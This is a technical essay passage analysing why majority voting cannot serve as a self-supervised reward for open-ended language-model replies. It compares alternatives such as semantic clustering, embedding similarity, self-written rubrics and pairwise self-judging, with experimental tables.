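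If the software has to name a winner, it needs a tie-break. In the experiments in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023), standard voting chose the first tied response in the list. With eight tied replies, the first would get a reward of 1 and the other seven would get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the first reply gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. The first reply therefore gets the largest advantage that a yes-or-no reward can give in a group of eight, solely because of its position in the list.

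The order of the rollouts is random, so every reply has a one-in-eight chance of an advantage of +2.65 and a seven-in-eight chance of −0.38. The average is zero whatever the reply contains, so the update is noise.

The alternative is to give tied replies the same reward. If all eight get a reward of 1, every advantage is zero. *Don't Peek at the Answer* uses a softer vote, which rewards each rollout with the share of the group that gave the same answer. Here that share would be one eighth for every rollout, so the advantages would again be zero.

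A researcher could easily miss this failure. The training program would not crash, and with the first-in-the-list rule, the rewards would look just like those from a hard math problem on which all eight answers were different.

### How likely is an exact repeat?

Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and the model gave each one a fairly confident probability of 0.8. The probability of producing that exact reply again is 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. If every possible reply were about this likely, the chance of a match among the 28 pairs in a group of eight would be roughly one in 10¹⁸, and the model would have to write about six billion replies to have an even chance of a repeat. Sampling 64 rollouts instead of eight makes no practical difference. Replies on HealthBench can also be much longer than 200 tokens, since Jayalath and colleagues penalized only those over 750.

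Real models are more likely to produce some replies than others, so repeats are more common than this estimate suggests, especially in short texts. At the same probability per token, a ten-token reply has about an 11% chance of coming up again. Jiang and colleagues found that two Qwen models answered a request for a social media motto with the same nine-word slogan. Lowering the sampling temperature would also produce more repeats, but these would mostly reflect which words the model assigns the highest probability.

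*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) measured repetition in machine translation by drawing 1,000 translations of each test sentence from models covering six language directions. On text similar to the training data, all 1,000 translations were different for between 3% and 37% of the sentences, depending on the languages. On a second set of test texts, the range was 42% to 87%. Current chat models probably repeat themselves more than these older models, which were trained only to translate. But a reply about hypertension runs to several paragraphs, so an exact repeat is less likely than it is for a single sentence.

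### Why "similar" cannot replace "equal"

The obvious fix is to count replies that are nearly the same as a single answer, which works well when answers are very short. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two answers as equal if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They checked their automatic test against 300 answers they had labeled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

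Sameness of meaning can be defined as an equivalence relation. Every sentence means the same as itself. If A means the same as B, then B means the same as A. If A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Any relation with these properties divides a set of answers into separate groups. Majority voting requires such groups so that the answers in each can be counted.

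Similarity doesn't have the last of these properties. Suppose reply A recommends less salt and more exercise, B recommends more exercise and measuring blood pressure at home, and C recommends measuring at home and seeing a doctor. A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have no advice in common. If the software compares each new reply with the first member of every existing group, the result depends on the order:

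- Starting with A, reply B joins A and C is alone, so A's group has two votes.
- Starting with C, reply B joins C, so A has only its own vote.
- Starting with B, both of the others join it, so A's group has three votes.

A stricter rule could require all members of a group to resemble each other, but B could still be grouped with either A or C. The vote would then depend on a choice unrelated to the quality of the replies.

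Longer texts make the problem worse because they can agree on some points and differ on others. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes this difficulty in GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. When the model rewrote a sentence, it might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. The researchers had to break the biographies into 150 claims and reconstruct a question for each before they could compare answers.

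A numerical similarity score doesn't solve this either. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two such lists measures how similar the texts are, with 1 as the maximum. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and found that between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the team identified the ideas. A vote that treated 0.8 as "equal" would therefore sometimes count different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", as the same answer. A higher threshold would separate more of these pairs but also split up replies that express the same idea in different words.

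### When the most common reply is not the best

The problem so far has been that votes can't be counted without a reliable way to tell whether two answers are the same. Even with a perfect test for this, majority voting might still reward the wrong answers.

Voting works in mathematics because a problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that a confident majority can be wrong only if the errors concentrate on one wrong answer. For example, if no wrong answer accounts for more than a third of the model's errors, any answer that the model gives more than a third of the time must be correct.

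When answers are written in prose, the good ones vary too, so they split the vote. Suppose a question has ten good answers, each of which the model gives 6% of the time, and one poor answer that it gives 40% of the time. The model gives a good answer 60% of the time, but the poor one easily wins the vote.

The most common reply may be a cliché. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and used another model to label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. If six of eight rollouts used the river and the other two used different ideas, a vote over ideas would reward the six and penalize the two. The team did not rate the metaphors for quality, and they note that the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. But someone who asks for a metaphor presumably doesn't want training to make the model less and less likely to offer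 anything else.

Majority voting could do more harm in health advice. Six of eight replies about hypertension might recommend diet and exercise, while the other two also ask whether the user takes ibuprofen or a decongestant, both of which can raise blood pressure. A perfect test of meaning would separate the two groups, and the vote would then penalize the more careful replies. Because all eight come from the same model, an omission that most of them share is as likely to come from the model's habits as from the point being unimportant.

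There is some evidence that the most typical text is not the best one. Chen and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2-L choose among several summaries of each government report. Asking for the most detailed summary instead of the one most consistent with the others raised the word overlap with an expert's summary from 40.2 to 42.4. However, word overlap is a crude measure of quality, and the model chose by judgment, not by counting votes.

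Some questions may have no single best reply. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge which reply in each pair was better, and the raters often disagreed.

### Borderline cases

An equality test that is too strict can count equal mathematical answers as different. Jayalath and colleagues compare the boxed answers as strings. Suppose the correct answer is 1/2, and eight rollouts give 1/2 twice, 0.5 twice, 2/4 once and 2 three times. Under string comparison, 2 wins with three votes, so the vote rewards the three wrong rollouts and penalizes the five correct ones. Equality between numbers is well defined, so a better test can fix this. A program that recognizes equal numbers would give 1/2 five votes and reverse the result.

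It is easy to check whether two multiple-choice answers match, but the most common answer can still be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that voting over 64 responses from a small model lowers accuracy on most hard science problems.

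Researchers can also turn an open-ended task into multiple choice. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) show the model two replies and ask which is better. The answer is a single letter, so a vote would be possible, but the model practices judging replies instead of writing them. The correct letter comes from existing preference data. When the team trained on these questions alone, the model's replies became much shorter, so they added some ordinary training with a reward model.

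Majority voting can work for code, even though two programs, like two prose answers, can be equivalent with hardly a line in common. Software can run the programs on the same inputs and group them by output. On ARCADE, a set of data-science tasks, Chen and colleagues found that this kind of vote raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 26.0% with a single response to 29.8%. Allowing small differences in the output raised it to 30.3%. The grouping depends on the inputs chosen, because programs that agree on a few test cases can still differ on others.

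Short factual answers, such as the few-word answers common in HotpotQA, are harder to classify because models phrase them in different ways. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) made voting possible by finding spans of text that several responses shared and counting the responses that contained each one. This method treats responses as agreeing if they contain the same words, which suits names and dates better than explanations.

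Like prose, a translation can be worded in many ways. Translations of a short sentence may repeat exactly, but the most common version can win with a tiny share of the votes. *Semantic Voting* gives two English translations of a German sentence that differ only in whether someone sinks "to" or "into" the ground, and an exact vote counts them as different answers.

### How much of the claim is absolute?

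Exact voting over whole replies of ordinary length is ruled out for any model that samples varied prose, however capable it is. But "voting" can also mean something looser. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) explains that a majority vote is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from machine translation. The general method scores each of N candidate answers by its average match with all the sampled answers:

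score(y) = (u(y, y_1) + … + u(y, y_N)) / N

The function u measures how well two answers match. If u is 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise, an answer's score is its share of the votes. If u can take values in between, candidates can get different scores even when no two are identical. According to the paper, researchers now use "self-consistency", originally the name for an exact vote, for many methods of this kind. This helps explain why some papers rule out voting on open-ended tasks while others report doing it.

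Papers can also give misleading reasons for ruling out majority voting. *SARL* (2026) leaves TTRL out of its comparison on open-ended tasks because TTRL "requires binary correctness labels". But TTRL makes its own labels from the vote. It can't do this on open-ended tasks because they lack a way to decide which replies count as the same answer.

Semantic clustering and semantic voting both loosen the requirement that replies match exactly, while rubrics score replies against separate criteria. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* gives a simple example of why grading similarity helps. Its translation models occasionally produced an empty translation. If all 1,000 samples are different, each gets one vote, so counting can't distinguish the empty translation from a good one. Most graded measures would score the empty one very low because it resembles none of the others. But these measures still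 favor typical replies, so a reply that resembles the rest because it shares their cliché or omission would still score well.

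## What can replace the vote for open-ended answers?

Researchers have replaced the exact vote in three main ways. They reward a reply for agreeing with the other replies to the same question, score it against a list of criteria, or compare replies in pairs. Each approach needs a model to read the replies, and that model's knowledge and biases affect the reward.

### Rewarding agreement in meaning

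The smallest change is to keep counting votes but let a model decide which answers are the same. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, did this with a method called Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). It sorts a group of G rollouts into clusters with the same meaning and rewards each rollout with its cluster's share of the group:

r_i = (number of rollouts in the same cluster as rollout i) / G

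If eight rollouts form clusters of four, three and one, EMPO gives them rewards of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, which become GRPO advantages of +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. A majority vote would give an advantage of +1 to the four rollouts in the largest cluster and −1 to the other four. EMPO penalizes a close second much less than a majority vote does, and an isolated answer much more.

EMPO's name comes from semantic entropy, which measures how widely the rollouts spread over different meanings. If p_j is the share of rollouts in cluster j, the semantic entropy is −Σ p_j log p_j. It is 0 when all eight rollouts agree, 0.97 in the example and 2.08 when no two agree. Rewarding large clusters lowers it over time. EMPO also uses it to choose questions. It skips those with very high entropy, because any agreement there is unreliable, and those with very low entropy, because more training might only make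 the model overconfident.

For mathematics, Zhang, Wu and colleagues formed the clusters with text-matching rules. For general questions, they used a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters to check whether the final answers of two rollouts implied each other. The model compares only the boxed answers, not the reasoning, so the method still needs an answer to extract. It works for short answers that can be worded in several ways, but comparing two pages of health advice is much harder.

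Qwen2.5 base models were trained on 18,000 questions from many fields without using the answers. On MMLU-Pro, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% when trained on the true answers. The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 32.7% to 58.8%, compared with 59.6% when trained on the true answers. However, putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the original base models to 46.8% and 51.4%, so most of the gain was available without this training.

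*SARL* tested EMPO on both math and fully open-ended tasks. On four math benchmarks, EMPO raised Qwen3-4B's average score by about 7 points, nearly as much as training on the true answers did. On WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, EMPO did worse than *SARL*'s own method, which rewards the structure of the model's reasoning and raised the average score by about 30%. EMPO may have done worse because whole replies rarely mean exactly the same thing, so most clusters would contain a single reply and give the model little to learn from.

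EMPO uses a small outside model to judge whether answers are equivalent. That model doesn't assess whether the answers are correct, so EMPO, like the majority vote, rewards any mistake that most of the rollouts share.

### Rewarding similarity to the other replies

*Semantic Voting*, a 2026 conference paper, avoids having to decide which replies are the same. It uses an embedding model and scores each reply by its average cosine similarity to the others:

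score(a_j) = (1/|C|) × Σ_{k≠j} cos(e_j, e_k)

Here C is the set of replies, |C| is its size, and e_j is the vector for reply a_j. This is nearly the minimum Bayes risk score from the previous section, with cosine similarity measuring how well two replies match.

Suppose reply A has a similarity of 0.9 to B and 0.8 to C, while B and C have a similarity of 0.6. The scores are 0.57 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.47 for C. A wins because it is most similar to the other two, although no two replies are identical.

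The full method has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses to each input, and the embedding model converts each final translation or summary into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and the method keeps only the largest cluster. This removes off-topic and broken replies that could distort the averages.
3. The method scores the remaining replies and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one.
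4. DPO trains the model to prefer the first reply in each pair.

The experiments compared this method with two other ways of choosing the pairs. In self-judging, the model grades its own replies on a five-point scale. In entropy minimization, the preferred reply is the one with the lowest entropy. All three methods used DPO with the same settings and trained on the test inputs without their reference answers.

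The table shows BLEU scores for six instruction-tuned models, averaged over translations from German, French, Russian and Spanish into English. BLEU measures translation quality by word overlap with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | Self-judging | Entropy minimization | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.1 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.2 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
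| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.9 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

Semantic voting raised the average for every model, though by only half a point for Llama-3-8B, and it did clearly worse than entropy minimization on Llama-3.2-3B. Its main advantage is that it never seriously lowered a score. Entropy minimization lowered Llama-3-8B's German score from 20.2 to 0, and a separate quality measure also fell to zero, so the model had presumably stopped producing usable translations. Its French score fell only from 24.3 to 22.4 under the same method, so a small drop in one language did not rule out a collapse in another.

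The next table shows ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with reference summaries. Each cell gives the score for news articles, then the score for medical articles. Qwen2.5-3B is missing because it produced no valid summaries before training, and Qwen2.5-1.5B produced none for the medical articles.

| Model | Before training | Self-judging | Entropy minimization | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
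| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.5 / – | 13.5 / – | 1.6 / – | 13.7 / – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 / 18.8 | 7.5 / 23.9 | 17.7 / 31.0 | 20.7 / 29.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.9 / 27.6 | 16.5 / 28.3 | 14.5 / 28.1 | 17.8 / 27.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.2 / 27.8 | 0.2 / 23.0 | 20.7 / 29.4 | 9.2 / 27.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.7 / 29.5 | 0.1 / 10.3 | 23.2 / 33.9 | 20.7 / 29.7 |

Entropy minimization produced the highest word overlap with the references on medical articles for three of the four models. But the Llama models' scores on BLEURT, a trained measure of whether two texts have the same meaning, fell by 2 to 5 points on these articles after entropy training and rose slightly after semantic voting. The entropy-trained models shared more words with the references but apparently conveyed less of their meaning.

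The weaker models' scores probably also reflect formatting. The prompts required the final answer inside a box, and the method left badly formatted replies out of the training pairs. When the researchers instead used those replies as the rejected half of each pair, Llama-3.2-1B, which often got the format wrong, improved its average BLEU score further, from 5.1 to 6.9. Qwen2.5-1.5B got it wrong less often, and its score fell from 18.4 to 15.7 because learning the format interfered with learning the task.

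In a control experiment, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in every pair to test whether the preferences themselves were responsible for the gains. Training on the swapped pairs consistently gave worse results than training on the original pairs and, in nearly all cases, worse results than no training. This is good evidence that replies close to the rest of the group tend to be better than replies far from it.

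However, the tendency is weak. The researchers compared the semantic-voting ranking of translations with a ranking by MetricX, a model trained to predict human quality ratings. Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was between 0.10 and 0.24. This means the two rankings put a pair of translations in the same order only 55% to 62% of the time, ignoring ties. Using just the top and bottom replies presumably helps, since the method is less likely to confuse them than two neighbors in the ranking.

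When the scores served as GRPO rewards, every small difference between replies affected the update. Results were competitive with EMPO's on average but varied much more between runs. Rounding the scores to five levels made training steadier.

This method relies on an outside embedding model, which needs little compute. Choosing the pairs took 0.1% to 5% of the time the other two methods needed. Changing the embedding model made little difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one alternative eliminated Llama-3.2-1B's gain.

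The method favors typical replies. After training, the spread of Qwen2.5-7B's replies in the embedding space shrank by 11% to 21%, depending on the task. *Semantic Voting* suggests raising the sampling temperature if variety matters. That may be enough for translation, where a typical version is often a good one, but it would do little to help a reply about hypertension that is the only one to include the most important warning.

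### Scoring replies against criteria

A similarity score doesn't identify what is good about a reply. Compute as Teacher (CaT), the method that Jayalath and colleagues developed, scores replies on specific points instead:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model combines them into a pseudo-reference.
3. The frozen copy reads the pseudo-reference and writes at least five yes-or-no criteria describing a good reply. The prompt asks for criteria that make a high score very difficult to achieve.
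4. A judge model, GPT-4o, checks every rollout against every criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria that the rollout meets.

In step 2, the frozen copy isn't given the user's question. Adding it made almost no difference in an early test on mathematics, and leaving it out helps keep the model from answering the question again.

For the user with mild hypertension, the criteria might be that the reply acknowledges the symptoms, suggests changes in diet and exercise, recommends seeing a healthcare provider, avoids a definitive diagnosis and has an empathetic tone. A rollout that meets all but the diagnosis criterion gets a reward of 4/5 = 0.8. If one other rollout also scores 0.8, four score 0.6 and two score 0.4, the group's mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.14. The advantages are then +1.41 for the two best rollouts, 0 for the middle four and −1.41 for the two worst.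 With eight rollouts and five criteria, the judge makes 40 checks for this question.

Jayalath and colleagues compared these rewards with three alternatives on HealthBench. The first used criteria physicians wrote for each training conversation. The second, direct judging, asked GPT-4o whether a rollout matched the pseudo-reference. The third fine-tuned the model to reproduce the pseudo-references, without a reward. The maximum score is 1, and standard errors are about 0.01.

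| Model | Before training | Self-written criteria | Physicians' criteria | Direct judging | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

For two of the three models, training on self-written criteria worked as well as training on the physicians' criteria, or better. This is surprising because the test grades replies to new conversations against physician-written criteria, which should favor models trained on physicians' criteria.

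The poor results for direct judging are limited evidence against it, because the prompt asked the judge whether the two texts were equivalent and told it to be as strict as possible. Two long replies to a patient are rarely equivalent, so this test has the same problem that made voting impossible. A judge that graded quality on a scale might have done better.

The pseudo-reference also accounts for less of the gain than the method's design suggests. In another test with Llama 3.1 8B, the frozen copy wrote the criteria from the question alone. The trained model scored 0.34, compared with 0.38 for the full method and 0.29 before training. More than half of the improvement was therefore possible with a checklist based on the question and a capable judge, without combining the rollouts into a pseudo-reference.

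That judge is the most important outside help in the method. Jayalath and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of two other judges and used Llama 3 70B to grade the results. The trained model scored 0.48 when the judge was a model of its own size and 0.54 when the judge was Llama 3.3 70B. (These scores can't be compared with those in the table, because the grader is different.) The larger judge may have been more accurate, or its judgments may have been closer to those of the grader, which is from the same family. The main experiments have a similar problem because GPT-4o both supplied the training rewards and graded the test. If GPT-4o tends to accept vague sentences as meeting a criterion, the model would learn to write them and the test wouldn't detect the problem.

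The criteria can also turn the model's mistakes into requirements. In one published example, a user asks for a hospital admission note for a 71-year-old man with a stroke and mentions one medication, warfarin. Qwen 3 4B wrote a criterion requiring the note to include "all relevant medications: warfarin, statin". The man has high cholesterol, and many patients with it take a statin, but the user never mentioned one. A rollout would have to invent the prescription to meet the criterion.

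Length is another possible source of bias, since a longer reply has more chances to meet each criterion. Jayalath and colleagues therefore gave replies over 750 tokens a penalty equal to the highest possible reward.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) tries to prevent bad criteria by getting them from several models. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question, and the method groups similar ones and keeps those on which the models agree. This makes an invented statin less likely to become a requirement, unless the models make the same assumption. But the method relies on three commercial models, and on a reference answer when one is available, so it is much further from learning without supervision. Yes-or-no criteria can also give all eight replies exactly the same score, in which case a judge compares the replies in pairs.

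### Comparing replies in pairs

Pairwise comparison can also provide the whole reward. The question "Which of these two replies is better?" has a short answer, so a method can count votes over judgments instead of replies. In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the policy judged its own replies this way.

For each prompt, the model writes four replies, which form six pairs. It then judges each pair four times, making 24 comparisons in all. A reply's basic reward is the number of comparisons it wins divided by 24. If the four replies win 10, 8, 4 and 2 comparisons, their advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. This scoring is a version of the Copeland method, a voting system that ranks candidates by their results in head-to-head contests.

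The model is also trained as a judge. Each judgment gets a reward of +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the four replies and −1 if it contradicts that ranking. This makes the judge more consistent, but it can't correct the ranking, because the ranking comes from the same judgments. If the model usually prefers flattering replies, this reward would teach it to prefer them every time.

Ou and colleagues corrected for two known biases. Language models often favor a reply because of its position in the prompt, so half of the judgments on each pair reverse the order of the replies. When the team removed this step, the judge began to favor the second reply. Judges also tend to favor longer replies, so the method counts a comparison only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and it gives more credit to shorter winners. Without this rule, the average summary quickly grew past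 1,000 tokens, compared with about 600 with it.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.4% to 59.9%. In this benchmark, a judge model compares replies to general questions with those of a fixed opponent. Removing the reward for consistent judging lowered the win rate to 54.5%, and removing the order reversal lowered it to 54.0%.

Earlier self-judging methods did worse with the same model. Self-Rewarding, in which the model grades each reply separately, reached 51.3%, and Meta-Rewarding, which also trains the judge, reached 54.7%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to these methods because Ou and colleagues removed the supervised fine-tuning they normally start with, to keep outside labels out of every method. Still, the result fits the translation and summarization experiments, where self-judging failed and the models also had to grade single replies.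 Ou and colleagues argue that relative judgments are easier than absolute ones for both people and models.

On summaries and stories, GPT-4o preferred the SERL-trained model's output to the original model's about 62% of the time. The trained model's summaries were 12% longer and its stories 21% longer, so GPT-4o's preference for length may explain part of this. In 99% of comparisons, SERL's summaries also beat those of a model trained to maximize word overlap with human summaries. Length is a problem here too, because the other model's summaries were only about a fifth as long.

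SERL needs the least outside help of the methods in this section because its training rewards use no other model and no labels. But those rewards depend entirely on the policy's own judgments, so the policy must already be able to judge writing fairly well. The method has no independent check on whether those judgments are good.

### Turning open-ended tasks into multiple choice

The multiple-choice method from the previous section also uses comparisons, but it takes the correct choice from existing data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues built about 20,000 questions from preference datasets, which record which of two replies a person or model preferred. They left out questions that the model being trained already answered correctly more than 85% of the time, then used ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. This makes open-ended tasks checkable, but it still depends on preference labels.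 The added training with a reward model, which prevents replies from becoming too short, requires even more preference data. Any bias in those datasets, such as a preference for confident or elaborate replies, becomes part of what counts as correct.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested the method on seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following. The average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, rose from 32.7 to 40.8. Training with the reward model alone, on about 20,000 general prompts, raised the average to 37.5. The multiple-choice run also used the reward model, but on only 5% of those prompts, so the reward model is unlikely to explain the larger gain. Training the model to choose between replies seems to have improved the replies it writes.

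The extra preference labels don't fully explain the gain either. DPO on the same pairs reached an average of only 33.8. The team suggests that DPO made the model imitate replies it would not have written, while the multiple-choice questions made it work out why one reply was better.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The average combines benchmarks with very different scales, and AlpacaEval 2.0 accounts for nearly half of the 3.3-point lead over reward-model training. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, the lead was only half a point, and its AlpacaEval score was lower than with the reward model alone.

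## How do the signals compare when the same model uses each?

We can't rank the signals by comparing results from different experiments, because the models, training questions and settings also differ. A fair comparison changes only the signal. Jayalath and colleagues did this with several rules for picking or combining eight rollouts. They first used each rule to choose an answer without training, then used some of the rules as rewards. They tested majority voting, lowest perplexity, synthesis, the model's own pick and mutual predictability.

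### The model's own pick and mutual predictability

In self-selected best-of-N (Self-BoN), the model reads eight of its own rollouts and chooses the one it judges best. This works for any kind of answer, but a model that can't tell good answers from bad ones will choose badly. Because it reads all eight, the model may also just choose the answer that most of them share.

Mutual predictability measures how easy a rollout is to predict from the others:

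1. The software puts seven of the eight rollouts in the prompt, in random order, and the remaining one last.
2. It computes the perplexity of the last rollout, given everything before it.
3. It repeats this with each rollout in last place and picks the one with the lowest perplexity.

Suppose reply A has a perplexity of 1.5 by itself and 1.4 after the other replies, because it makes points that they don't. Reply B has a perplexity of 2.0 by itself but 1.2 after the others, because it repeats their advice. The lowest-perplexity rule picks A, while mutual predictability picks B. Mutual predictability therefore favors agreement, as a vote does, but doesn't require a test of whether two replies give the same answer.

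Perplexity mostly measures agreement in wording. The rollouts that Jayalath and colleagues analyzed averaged about 630 tokens, and the final answer to a math problem takes up only a few of those. Two solutions with different answers can therefore have nearly the same average perplexity if they are worded alike.

### Choosing an answer without training

The table shows each rule's scores with eight rollouts per question and no training. HealthBench scores have a maximum of 1, and MATH-500 scores are the share of correct answers. Standard errors are about 0.01 on HealthBench and 0.02 on MATH-500.

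| Rule | Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | Qwen 3 4B, HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench | Gemma 3 4B, MATH-500 | Qwen 3 4B, MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Lowest perplexity | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Mutual predictability | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Majority vote | – | – | – | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
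| Model's own pick | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Synthesis | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

For all three models, picking the rollout with the lowest perplexity did slightly worse on MATH-500 than taking a single response. Each difference is only 0.02, so the rule may not be harmful, but nothing here suggests that it helps. PaLM-540B's probabilities were a similarly weak guide. Mutual predictability did little better, except perhaps with Llama on MATH-500.

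The majority vote and the model's own pick scored within 0.02 of each other on MATH-500 for every model. Both helped Llama most, probably because its single responses were often wrong, which left more room for improvement. On HealthBench, where a vote is impossible, the model's own pick raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Synthesis raised HealthBench scores by 0.05 or 0.06 on every model. A rule that picks one rollout can't do better than the best of the eight, whereas a combined reply can include a warning from one rollout and a follow-up question from another. A reply earns HealthBench credit for each criterion it meets, so covering more points tends to raise its score. The synthesis prompt encourages this coverage with an instruction to preserve the key insights of all the rollouts.

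On MATH-500, synthesis gave a different answer from the majority vote on 5% to 15% of questions. With Qwen, synthesis was 5 points more accurate than the vote, so it must have been right where the vote was wrong on at least about 5% of all questions. With Llama, both methods scored 0.53, so synthesis gained about as many questions as it lost by departing from the majority.

On five of the 500 questions (1%), synthesis was right when none of the rollouts were, so voting or picking a single rollout could not have found the answer. In one of these, Gemma 3 4B had to apply a formula to a complex number repeatedly. All eight rollouts contained calculation errors, including a failed division in the first step, and the combined response corrected them.

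Jayalath and colleagues tested whether synthesis does well only because it gives the model a ninth attempt. When they had Qwen 3 4B rewrite a single rollout, the result was only slightly better than the original. Adding more rollouts kept improving Gemma's synthesized answers on MATH-500, but the benefit on HealthBench leveled off after about four rollouts.

### The same rules as rewards

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that Jayalath and colleagues trained with more than one of these rules, and they didn't train it with the model's own pick or mutual predictability. The table shows each rule's scores when used to choose from eight rollouts, alongside the trained model's scores from a single response. Before training, a single response scored 0.29 on HealthBench and 0.42 on MATH-500.

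| Rule | HealthBench, choosing | HealthBench, after training | MATH-500, choosing | MATH-500, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Majority vote | – | – | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Synthesis | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity did not improve accuracy on MATH-500, but training with low perplexity as the reward raised accuracy by 9 points. The three selection rules differed by up to 13 points in accuracy when used to choose answers, while the models trained on them differed by only 5 points. A rule that picks answers poorly can therefore still work as a reward.

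This is possible because a reward affects every rollout in the group. Suppose three of eight rollouts give the correct answer, 7, and the other five give five different wrong answers. A rule that picks a rollout at random will be right 37.5% of the time, no more often than a single response. When it picks a 7, all three correct rollouts get a reward of 1, and each has an advantage of +1.29. When it picks a wrong answer, only that rollout gets a reward of 1, and each correct rollout has an advantage of −0.38. A correct rollout's advantage averages +0.25, so random picks would still make the correct answer more likely.

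The result reverses if the five wrong rollouts all give the same answer. A wrong pick then gives each correct rollout −1.29, and the average becomes −0.32. The rule is right equally often in both cases, but it helps only when the wrong answers are scattered.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, derive a general condition for when a reward helps. They consider a simplified update in which an answer's probability grows when its reward is above average and shrinks when it is below. If r is the reward and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

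rate of change in accuracy = Cov(r, c) / Std(r)

Accuracy therefore rises whenever correct answers get higher rewards on average than wrong ones, even if the answer with the highest reward is often wrong. The formula treats each question separately, so it only roughly describes real GRPO training.

The gain from the lowest-perplexity reward on MATH-500 may therefore come partly from checking whether answers match, and perplexity may contribute little. A training run with random picks would test this, but Jayalath and colleagues' comparison doesn't include one.

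The HealthBench result is harder to interpret because Jayalath and colleagues never state how they computed the perplexity reward there. Their general procedure implies that they replaced the synthesized reply with the one that had the lowest perplexity and kept the rest of the method the same. If so, perplexity determined only which reply the criteria came from. The model scored 0.33, no better than the 0.34 it reached with criteria based on the question alone, so the checklist and the judge could account for the whole gain.

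The MATH-500 ranking is also uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 0.02, so if the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.03. Synthesis and majority voting differ by 0.03, and majority voting and lowest perplexity differ by 0.02. A test of 500 questions produces a standard error of about 0.02 by itself, so the reported errors probably leave out variation between training runs. On HealthBench, synthesis leads lowest perplexity by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.014. This difference is much less likely to be due to chance, but it comes from one run with one model.

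GPT-4o was both the judge during training and the grader on HealthBench, which may have inflated both trained models' scores. This is less of a problem when comparing the two models with each other.

The paper also reports two sets of scores for Llama when it uses synthesis without training. The comparison of selection rules gives 0.35 and 0.53, but the comparison with the trained model gives 0.32 and 0.52. With the lower HealthBench score, synthesis would only tie with the model's own pick.

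### Self-certainty against majority voting

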